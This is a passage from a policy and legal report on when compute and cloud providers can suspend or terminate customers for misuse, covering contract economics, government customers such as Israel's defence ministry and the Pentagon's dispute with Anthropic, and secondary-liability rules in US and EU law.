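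### What it costs to end a large contract

AWS could lose Parler's fees without much difficulty, but a specialist provider may depend on a few very large customers. CoreWeave, for example, signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *Cloud Provider CoreWeave Inks $11.9 Billion Contract With OpenAI*, 2025). Two later expansions brought the total to as much as $22.4 billion (CoreWeave, 2025).

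If OpenAI pays the full $11.9 billion of the first contract in equal instalments, CoreWeave will receive $2.38 billion a year, or about $200 million a month. The published agreement does not let CoreWeave terminate for misuse. If it did, and OpenAI owed nothing after termination, CoreWeave would give up $7.1 billion of future income by terminating after two years. How much of that it recovered would depend on how soon it found another customer and at what price.

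| What happens to the servers | Income over the remaining three years | Compared with keeping OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rents them | $0 | $7.1 billion less |
| Empty for six months, then rented for 30% less | $4.2 billion | $3.0 billion less |
| Empty for six months, then rented at the same price | $6.0 billion | $1.2 billion less |
| Empty for six months, then rented for 25% more | $7.4 billion | $0.3 billion more |

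These figures leave out the electricity that idle servers would save, the cost of preparing them for a new customer, and depreciation. Chips from 2025 may be worth less in 2027, when faster ones are available.

The last row is plausible. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog*. In August its chief executive called its capacity "sold out" (Gerut, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*, 2026). CoreWeave has some protection if demand falls, because Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused. But that agreement was initially worth $6.3 billion, less than the income in this example, and it may not cover servers that CoreWeave chose to empty.

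Scarcity therefore lets the provider terminate at little cost just when the customer would find it hardest to replace the machines, and it gives the provider a reason to look for a breach. If OpenAI had to pay 25% more elsewhere, the same three years would cost it an extra $1.8 billion, plus any business it lost during the move.

A contract can make the customer cover the provider's loss if the provider terminates for misuse. Meta, for example, would owe CoreWeave the remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earned by renting out the machines again. Such a term protects the provider only if the customer can pay, and a start-up that had lost its computing might have no income left.

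Suspension is much cheaper. If OpenAI stopped paying during a full suspension, CoreWeave would lose about $13 million in 48 hours and $180 million in 28 days. If the suspension covered only a tenth of the servers, it would lose about $18 million in 28 days.

### Lenders and users

CoreWeave's lenders also have an interest in these decisions. In July 2025, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy and maintain equipment for its agreement with OpenAI, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that represented the lenders. If the contract ended, CoreWeave would still owe the money. Its company-wide net interest expense was $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $280 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Losing $200 million in monthly income would make that interest harder to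 pay.

Some loans depend on a particular customer. One loan document that Boardroom Alpha reproduces names a specific order form and sets a minimum amount of available money, between $50 million and $100 million depending on the date. Lenders who rely on an order like that will probably want to know in advance when the provider can end it. The provider can negotiate this before it borrows, for example by promising lenders notice of a serious breach and time to help find a replacement customer.

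CoreWeave has become somewhat less dependent on single contracts. Its largest customer accounted for no more than 35% of its contracted future revenue at the end of 2025, down from 85% a year earlier, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its earlier loans of this type relied on customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due. For a newer one, it borrowed for about five years against contracts averaging about three years, so the lenders accepted the risk that customers would not renew. Lenders who accept that risk may also be more willing to accept a right to terminate for misuse, though they would expect it to be narrow.

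The people who use the customer's service have no say in the breach or the response to it. CoreWeave (2025) said when it announced the first contract that the capacity would help OpenAI serve "hundreds of millions of users". OpenAI has other suppliers and could move some of the work, but when spare chips are scarce, a sudden loss of servers could slow its answers or stop them. A hospital or school that had broken no rule could lose a tool it relied on, so cutting off the servers is justified only if the harm from the misuse is serious.

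### What an appeal should contain

An appeal lets the 100 innocent customers in the earlier example correct the mistake. It has to be cheap, and it has to be quick because a small company might go out of business while it waits. The provider should give its reasons in writing and show the customer the evidence, withholding only what would expose an informant or a police investigation. A customer told only that it "violated the policy" cannot explain that what looked like a suspicious training run was the processing of a batch of medical records.

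The person who hears the appeal should not have made the original decision or work in sales or on the provider's own AI models. For a small customer, a trained employee could answer the appeal within two working days. For a contract worth billions, the parties need an outside decision-maker like the panel in the draft clause, especially when the provider could rent the machines to someone else at a higher price.

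The contract should specify whether service continues during the appeal. A sensible default is to continue service for everything except the disputed use, unless the provider has evidence of danger to life. The contract should also specify what the customer receives if it wins, since restoring the service is not enough if the customer lost a month of a training run. The customer could get its fees back, extra time at the end of the contract and compensation up to an agreed limit. Without such remedies, a mistaken suspension costs the provider little, so it has less reason to be careful.

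### Time to move

If the customer loses the appeal, it needs time to move its data and its users. CoreWeave's standard terms allow up to 30 days after an account closes to recover data before CoreWeave deletes it, but this does not keep the customer's service running.

Thirty days may not be enough to copy the data. A developer with 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of training data and models would need about nine days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, but about three months over one a tenth as fast. The contract should therefore set the transition period according to the amount of data and the connection available, and require the provider to keep that connection open.

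The forbidden use should stop on the first day. The provider can also bar new training runs but let the customer's existing services continue on fewer and fewer servers as their users move elsewhere. The customer should pay the old price during this time, perhaps in advance, since a provider may doubt that a departing customer will pay its last bill. The contract should state who warns the users and when the provider must confirm that it has deleted the data.

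These terms assume that most of the customer's work is harmless. If the customer has trained a model to design nerve agents, a transition period would let the customer take the model to another provider. In such a case, the contract should allow the provider to cut off access immediately and preserve the files until a court or the police decide what to do with them.

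## When the customer is a government

A retailer that uses rented servers to intercept its customers' phone calls commits a crime in most countries. But a government can pass a statute authorising its intelligence service to intercept the same calls, and its own lawyers will usually decide how far the statute goes. A contract clause requiring the customer to obey the law is then little help to the provider.

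A government can also classify its work. Its secrecy laws may then prevent a provider's managers from learning what runs on their machines, and forbid the few employees with security clearances from telling them. The expert panel in the rewritten "harm humanity" clause would also need clearances, which it would have to get from the customer it was judging.

A private customer in a dispute with its provider can sue or leave. A government can also cancel its other contracts with the provider, tell its contractors to stop dealing with the provider, or, in an emergency, order the provider to deliver. These powers matter mainly when the customer is an army, a police force or an intelligence service, and much less when a tax office rents servers to process returns. One government contract often covers all of these agencies.

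### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms, or that anyone had used its Azure cloud or its AI to harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. It also admitted that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds.

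On 6 August, the Guardian and two partners published an investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a segregated area of Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, were stored in the Netherlands. The documents did not show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three of the intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes. Microsoft replied that it had not known about the surveillance. The Israeli military denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing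 data.

Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it needed only evidence that the ministry had broken them. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling to look for it without opening the ministry's files. According to Smith's *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the reviewers used Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. On 25 September, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry and left the ministry's other services running.

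Billing records alone could hardly have justified that decision, because a terabyte of phone calls looks the same on a bill as a terabyte of satellite pictures. The newspaper learned the purpose from its sources, and Smith acknowledged that they had information Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from accessing. Microsoft also had correspondence to search, because its engineers had reportedly worked with the unit every day to design the system. A bare-metal provider that only delivers servers and doesn't work with the customer would have much less evidence.

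Microsoft's cut-off came 50 days after the investigation appeared. Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Guardian report in the Irish Examiner, *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Israeli military officials told local newspapers that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability, as Berger (2025) notes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. The officials had an obvious motive to play down the damage, but the dates support their account. The surveillance probably continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

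Rights groups asked Microsoft to do more. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Access Now and others published a letter urging the company to avoid contributing to abuses. In May 2026, the digital-rights group EFF and four other organisations asked it to release its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

Later that month, the head of Microsoft Israel left. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about what the ministry did with its systems. A provider can therefore lack information that its local staff have, particularly if some of them hold clearances from the customer.

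Microsoft published its final statement on the matter, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026. It left the findings unchanged and added that the ministry had had a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts, closer control of foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The stricter reviews would have helped most in 2021, when Unit 8200 first proposed the project.

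The ministry has since moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. According to Globes, it wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Amazon and Google signed a contract with Israel that makes a cut-off like Microsoft's much harder. Under the $1.2 billion deal, called Project Nimbus, they agreed to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud services to its public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government entities.

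In December 2020, before Google bid on Israel's Project Nimbus contract, one of its lawyers warned executives by email that they would have to accept a "non negotiable contract" and that the government could change the terms on its own. The email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024), along with an Israeli overview of the contract. According to the overview, the government may make any use of any service in the supplier's catalogue, and only "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. Israel's finance ministry calls those terms confidential.

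In an internal report from January 2021, Google predicted that it would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the cloud and could not restrict what the defence ministry or the security services moved onto it, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them, which for an Israeli agency is mainly Israeli law. Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances to receive information that they could not share with the company.

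Google hired a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the deal, and it advised Google to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. That advice seems incompatible with a contract that gave every agency access to Google's whole catalogue. Google went ahead with the deal, expecting the data centre to bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027.

Google says publicly that the ministries using Nimbus agree to its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Even if the ministries do agree to those terms, the terms may give Google little control. According to a second internal report, written after Google won the contract, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the way "most advantageous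 to the customer". When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the companies could ever end the service, he said the tender requirements did not allow it.

In October 2025, the Guardian reported a further term, under which Google and Amazon would alert Israel if a foreign court obtained Israeli data from them and forbade them to reveal it. The company involved would send Israel a payment matching the foreign country's dialling code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Both companies denied evading their legal obligations.

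Amazon has said much less than Google about Nimbus. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, the Guardian reported in November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run facial recognition on images of Palestinians. Under the reported Nimbus terms, Amazon could object to that use but could not refuse to serve the unit responsible.

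| | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Project Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Microsoft's standard terms, which ban mass surveillance of civilians | Terms that Israel adjusted and keeps secret |
| Power to refuse one unit | Yes; Microsoft used it in 2025 | No |
| Where the data sits | Partly in the Netherlands and Ireland | In Israel |
| Leaving | Microsoft disabled services about six weeks after it announced a review | Israel can extend the contract up to 23 years |

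The location of the data matters because foreign courts can issue orders affecting data centres on their own territory. In a 2022 opinion obtained by +972 Magazine, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Under Nimbus, the data centres are in Israel and Israeli courts have exclusive jurisdiction over the contract.

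### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department is the clearest example of how a government can respond to a supplier that insists on restricting how its product is used, although Anthropic supplies models rather than hardware.

The US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic accepted most military and intelligence uses of its Claude models but wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Officials said they had no plans for either use but would not let a company set conditions on military operations.

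The two sides could agree about present plans and still disagree about the contract, because "lawful" uses include some that Anthropic was unwilling to support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Department policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and the department can rewrite the policy. Amodei objected to these weapons partly because he considered current models too unreliable for the task.

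On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label mainly to keep out suppliers through which an adversary could spy or commit sabotage. Hegseth had also threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Anthropic replied that Claude could hardly be both a danger to the military and essential to it.

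The department issued designations under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

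The rulings are largely compatible in law because they apply different statutes, and one court can find evidence of a risk while another finds that officials acted out of anger. But both designations came from the same quarrel, so one court's finding of an unlawful motive is awkward for the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major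 cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other upheld.

### What the dispute means for the clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their own clouds. In March 2026, each said it would keep offering the model to customers for work unconnected with the Defense Department. The designation therefore left Claude on the clouds but required the companies to separate defence work from other work. A cloud company that had built a military product on Claude had to replace the model, even though it had no part in the dispute.

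The cloud provider may also have more practical control than the developer, because it has the machines. Anthropic told the California court in March that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the military was running it in classified systems, and that any update would need approval from the government and from Amazon, the cloud provider. If so, Anthropic's restrictions depended on the contract and on what it had trained the model to refuse.

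The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to cloud companies. If a supplier's ability to influence a model is a security risk, the ability to turn off the servers that run it looks like a larger one. The court ruled only on Anthropic's case, using evidence about Anthropic, and the large cloud companies had not publicly demanded similar exceptions. But a cloud company negotiating a right to suspend service to a military customer now has to consider that the department might treat the request itself as a warning sign.

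Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, so they benefit when its sales grow, but they also compete for the department's business and could take on military work that Anthropic doesn't do. A developer in Anthropic's position can't assume that its cloud supplier will defend its restrictions.

### Contracts for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's demand was general policy before the department broke with Anthropic. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to all of the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The memorandum is an internal order, not a statute, so a later secretary could withdraw it. It also cannot by itself change a contract that a supplier has signed, though the department can refuse to renew one. Outsiders cannot easily count the contracts that now include the wording, because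 the department publishes few of them and classifies some.

Whether the order covers plain computing is less certain. A cloud company that sells the department a language model is clearly supplying AI services, but one that rents it bare servers probably is not, even if the department later installs a model on them. Many cloud contracts include both models and servers, and a buyer will prefer one rule for the whole contract.

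In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for civilian agencies' contracts. It would give the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and make the contractor responsible for the compliance of the companies whose AI it resells. Under such a clause, a cloud company that sold Claude to an agency would be promising any lawful use even though Anthropic forbade some uses. The company would have to get an exception from Anthropic, offer another model or risk a breach of contract. The draft is not binding, so a company bidding for civilian work has to check whether the tender contains a version of the clause.

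"Any lawful use" is technically a permitted-use clause, but it is so broad that it removes restrictions. It also doesn't specify which laws apply or as of what date. OpenAI addressed this in its agreement with the department, reached just after the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed. The extract OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes" but prohibits letting the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change could not expand what the department may do.

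Fixing the law as of the signing date protects a supplier against a later, more permissive statute. It doesn't restrict conduct that was already lawful on that date, such as buying location records, unless the contract covers it separately. OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans a few days later, after public criticism, which suggests its lawyers had noticed the same gap.

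### Who should have the last word

Hegseth's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president and legislature, who control the army and answer for it, but nobody elected the head of a software company. The argument is strong when a few suppliers could together deny an elected government a capability that its legislature has approved. It is a weaker reason to make any single company sign a contract, because a company that declines to sell does not overrule the government, which can buy elsewhere or build its own. The argument also offers little to people outside the electorate, such as the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Israel's Unit 8200 recorded.

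Military planners have the more practical worry that an army relying on a cloud provider for intelligence or logistics could lose lives if the provider cut off access during an operation. Berger, a legal scholar who broadly welcomes Microsoft's decision, accepts that a company holding a security agency's data must be extremely cautious before cutting off access. He also expects agencies to avoid private suppliers if cut-offs become common. But this is an objection to sudden suspension. An army can plan around a restriction that both sides know about at signing, and a long notice period addresses much of the remaining concern.

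Berger argues for a supplier's role mainly on human rights grounds. Courts in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and an intelligence service under pressure after a failure, as Unit 8200 was after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, has reasons to collect more than it needs. The supplier may then be the only outsider able to object. But a supplier sees very little of what it would have to weigh. Several intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the recordings had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Microsoft could not test that claim or the claim that the same recordings helped officers find pretexts for arrests. It did not need to settle either point because it had a clear rule against mass surveillance of civilians. This is a good reason for providers to rely on narrow rules written in advance.

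A company's owners and staff may also refuse on grounds of conscience, whether or not refusing changes anything. Sofia Liguori, a Google DeepMind engineer who worked on saving electricity, told Breese that she felt hypocritical discussing good uses of AI while nobody mentioned Nimbus. Conscience is a sufficient reason for a company not to bid, but a poorer reason to sign, take the money and then control how an army uses what it has bought, particularly when the army depends on the service. A company that consistently raises objections only after employees protest will also have trouble persuading a government that it is acting on principle.

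A government is equally free to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions. The department could have let Anthropic's contract end and bought from OpenAI. The designation went further by also affecting Anthropic's dealings with other defence contractors. If a government may do that to any company that asks for a restriction, few companies will ask, and voters will learn less about what the government wants to do with AI.

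The arguments about rights and conscience should weigh most before anyone signs a contract, and the argument about reliability should weigh most once the service is running. A provider that opposes a kind of military work therefore has the best case for refusing it at the start, when there is no service to interrupt.

### Before signing and afterwards

A provider negotiating with a government should settle at least these points in the contract:

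- which agencies may use the service, and whether the government can add others without asking;
- whether the provider's use policy or the government's terms prevail, and whether either side can change them alone;
- which country's law defines lawful use, and as of what date;
- where the data will sit and which courts can hear a dispute;
- who will investigate a complaint about classified work, for example a retired judge whom both sides accept and who already has a clearance;
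- which services the provider may suspend, on what evidence and after how much notice;
- what restrictions come with any model that the provider resells.

The provider should also decide who at headquarters will know enough about the project to judge it. If only cleared employees in the customer's country know that much, the company has in effect left the judgement to them.

A large government may refuse most of the listed terms. The provider can then bid for part of the work, leave its AI services out of the offer, or withdraw. For Nimbus, Google's consultants recommended something close to leaving out the AI services, when Google could still have done so.

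After signing, the provider has much less power to restrict how the agency uses the service. Under standard US terms for commercial purchases, a change to the contract generally needs both signatures, so the provider cannot bind the agency by updating an online policy. The government can end the contract for its own convenience, but the supplier must keep performing during a dispute. GSA's version has for years also barred suppliers from suspending an agency they believe has broken their licence. They must bring a claim and keep the service running. So unless the parties negotiate different terms, a provider that discovers a forbidden use by a US agency is closer to Google's position under Nimbus than to Microsoft's in 2025.

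A provider cannot stop a government customer from passing a new law, classifying a project that used to be open, or moving its data before an investigation ends. The provider can refuse to sell services that the contract does not cover, object publicly where secrecy laws allow, and decline to renew. It may have to wait a long time before it can decline, since under the Nimbus contract Israel decides whether to extend.

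## Who answers for misuse at each layer

When criminals use a chatbot to defraud pensioners, every company in the supply chain has provided something the criminals needed, and most have done nothing wrong. The victims still have to decide whom to sue, and a regulator has to decide whom to investigate.

Four questions help to divide the responsibility:

- Who could have known about the misuse?
- Who could have prevented it at the least cost?
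- Who profited from it?
- Who had promised to act?

### Applying the four questions

A company can't reasonably answer for misuse it couldn't have discovered. But it should answer for misuse it would have discovered with ordinary care, because otherwise it could protect itself by leaving complaints unread.

The question about cost comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should fall on whoever could have avoided them at the lowest cost. That cost includes harm to innocent customers, so the model developer can normally stop the pension fraud at the lowest cost, by closing the criminals' account. If the developer knows about the fraud and refuses to act, the infrastructure provider may become the remaining company that can stop it at the lowest cost.

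Profit is a weaker guide to responsibility, since every supplier earns something from ordinary service. It matters more when a company earns extra because of the misuse, as a host does when it charges spammers double and asks no questions.

A contractual promise normally binds a company only to the other party, but public assurances also matter because customers and regulators may take fewer precautions if a developer says it monitors its models closely.

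The table applies these questions to a user who commits fraud with a hosted model, where none of the suppliers took part.

| Layer | What it could know | Cheapest useful step | Profit from the fraud | Usual promise | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The buyer, rarely the use | Check buyers before the sale | None beyond the price of the chips | To obey export law | Careless sales |
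| Data-centre landlord | The tenant and its power draw | Obey a court order | Ordinary rent | Space, power and cooling | Almost nothing |
| Bare-metal provider | Complaints, unusual load or traffic | Send complaints to the developer; limit service if it refuses | Ordinary rent | Working machines; seldom any supervision | Ignoring good evidence |
| Managed cloud | The same, plus activity in its own tools | Turn off one service or account | Usage fees | Mostly a right to enforce its policy, not a duty | Ignoring good evidence; misuse of models it runs itself |
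| Model developer | Prompts and answers | Refuse the request or close the account | Usage fees | Published safety and usage policies | Weak safeguards and slow responses |
| Application company | The conversation and the user's account | Block the user | Fees from the user | To follow the developer's policy | Poor design and supervision of its service |
| End user | Their own purpose | Not commit the fraud | The stolen money | To follow the terms | The fraud itself |

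If the developer is the wrongdoer, it moves to the bottom row, and the infrastructure provider bears more of the responsibility. The table is a guide to what is fair, but courts ask narrower questions, and US courts often excuse a supplier that did less than it should have.

### When ordinary service becomes aiding wrongdoing

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. The leading American case on online services arose from the January 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, where a gunman killed 39 people for the terrorist group ISIS. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited on their platforms and had done too little about it.

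In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It asked whether the companies had culpably associated themselves with the attack, and criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. The companies had treated ISIS like their billion other users, a relationship the Court called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent" (quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy).

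Under this test, a company that gives a great deal of direct help may be liable even if it knows few details, while one that gives remote help must know and intend much more to be liable. The Court drew on *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the books for a burglar for five years. She was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, although she was not there and did not plan it.

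The Court also left room for claims against suppliers of unusually dangerous goods. It cited a 1943 case in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. A provider that rented a large cluster to a known ransomware group, and sent engineers to tune the machines for it, would resemble the bookkeeper or the drug company much more than Twitter.

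Most compute providers would have a good defence against a claim over the pension fraud, because they rented general-purpose machines to a lawful business. But a provider with a few large customers can't claim indifference as easily as Twitter could. It negotiates with each of them, and its engineers may speak to theirs every day. That contact makes it harder for the provider to deny knowing what the developer was doing, though it reveals little about what the developer's users were doing.

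The ruling's reach is disputed. In a concurrence, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called it "narrow in important respects" and said its principles might not carry over to other contexts, according to *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies*, a University of Chicago law comment. The Court nevertheless applied the ruling to physical goods in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), when it unanimously dismissed Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by supplying dealers they knew to be careless. A chip maker could rely on that decision if someone misused its chips.

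### Cox v. Sony and the limits of a copyright ruling

Cox Communications sells internet access to millions of American homes. Record companies sent it more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and sued because Cox kept serving many of those subscribers. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) that a service provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service "is tailored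 to that infringement". All nine justices ruled for Cox, but only seven joined the opinion that set this rule.

Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected an older test, under which a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept other forms of secondary liability available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

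The ruling protects compute providers well in copyright cases. Suppose a developer trains a model on pirated novels and the novelists sue the company that rented it the chips. The chips can train a model on any text, so the service isn't tailored to piracy. Unless the provider encouraged the developer to use pirated books, the claim should fail even if the novelists had repeatedly complained to the provider.

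*Cox* gives much less protection against claims over fraud, hacking or physical injury. Congress never wrote general rules on contributory copyright infringement, so judges developed them, partly by borrowing from patent law. Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (2026) explains that the *Cox* majority continued this practice, and the majority's two routes to liability resemble two categories in the patent statute. A court hearing a claim about a cyberattack has no reason to start from patent law and would look instead to the statute the victim sued under and to general tort law.

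Both decisions show reluctance to hold a company liable merely because it knew about misuse and kept providing an ordinary service. Providers' lawyers will cite *Cox* for that idea in all kinds of cases, and some judges will find it persuasive, but *Cox* binds them only in copyright cases.

Other American rules give more weight to knowledge. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver can be liable for the crash. Courts have mostly applied the doctrine to physical objects and physical injuries, so a victim would have to persuade a court to extend it to rented servers. Suppliers can also be liable under state nuisance law. In a 2004 case about polluted groundwater in Modesto, a California appeals court held that makers of dry-cleaning equipment and solvents could be liable if they had instructed users to dispose of waste improperly, but not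 merely for selling the products. By analogy, a compute provider that helped a customer set up a dangerous system would be more likely to be liable than one that only delivered the servers.

### The European hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act governs how providers word and apply their restrictions (Article 14) and limits their liability for illegal material on their machines (Article 6). A hosting company is not liable for information it stores for a customer as long as it doesn't actually know that the information or activity is illegal. To be exempt from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the problem, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the material or disables access to it.

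Suppose a German bank tells a cloud company that one of the company's servers holds a fake copy of the bank's website, and gives the exact address. The company can recognise the fraud without a detailed legal analysis, so it now has knowledge of it and must act. If the bank wrote only that "criminals use your cloud", the letter would not have this effect.

A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the bank shows that the host broke some other law, usually a national one.

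Article 8 forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or search for illegal activity. A court can still order a host to remove particular material. The ban limits governments, so a provider may choose to monitor its customers, subject to its contracts and privacy law.

The exemption fits a stored fake website or malware file better than it fits a running AI model. If a model on rented servers gives a patient dangerous advice, the harm comes from an answer the model has just computed, and lawyers could argue over whether that answer counts as "information stored" by the customer. The exemption is also meant for companies with a neutral, technical role. A bare-metal provider that never sees the model's answers would have a good claim to it, while a cloud company that helped design the medical service, or sold it as its own, might have none.

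### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk AI system on the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. The Act calls this company the "provider", which in this report means the supplier of the computing. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. The company must manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

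Under Article 25, another company in the chain takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants could take on those duties.

The original developer must then give the agency information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A use restriction can therefore reduce an AI system supplier's duties under EU law, but this rule does not apply to companies that rent out servers.

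Paragraph 4 is the part most likely to affect compute providers. It requires a written agreement between the developer and any third party that supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the developer needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

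Paragraph 4 is better read as usually excluding bare-metal rental but probably including a cloud's tools for training or monitoring models. A literal reading would include raw compute, because renting servers is a service and a recruitment tool uses servers, but it would also include the electricity. The Act's introductory text describes a narrower group: companies whose products the developer incorporates into its system for purposes such as training, testing and integration. No court has had to decide the question, because the article does not yet apply to high-risk systems.

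It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

A cautious provider can comply with little effort even if the literal reading is right. The recruitment company might need to know where the servers are, how the provider secures them and how long it keeps its logs. Paragraph 4 doesn't require the provider to judge whether the tool treats applicants fairly.

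### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm and set different expectations for each.

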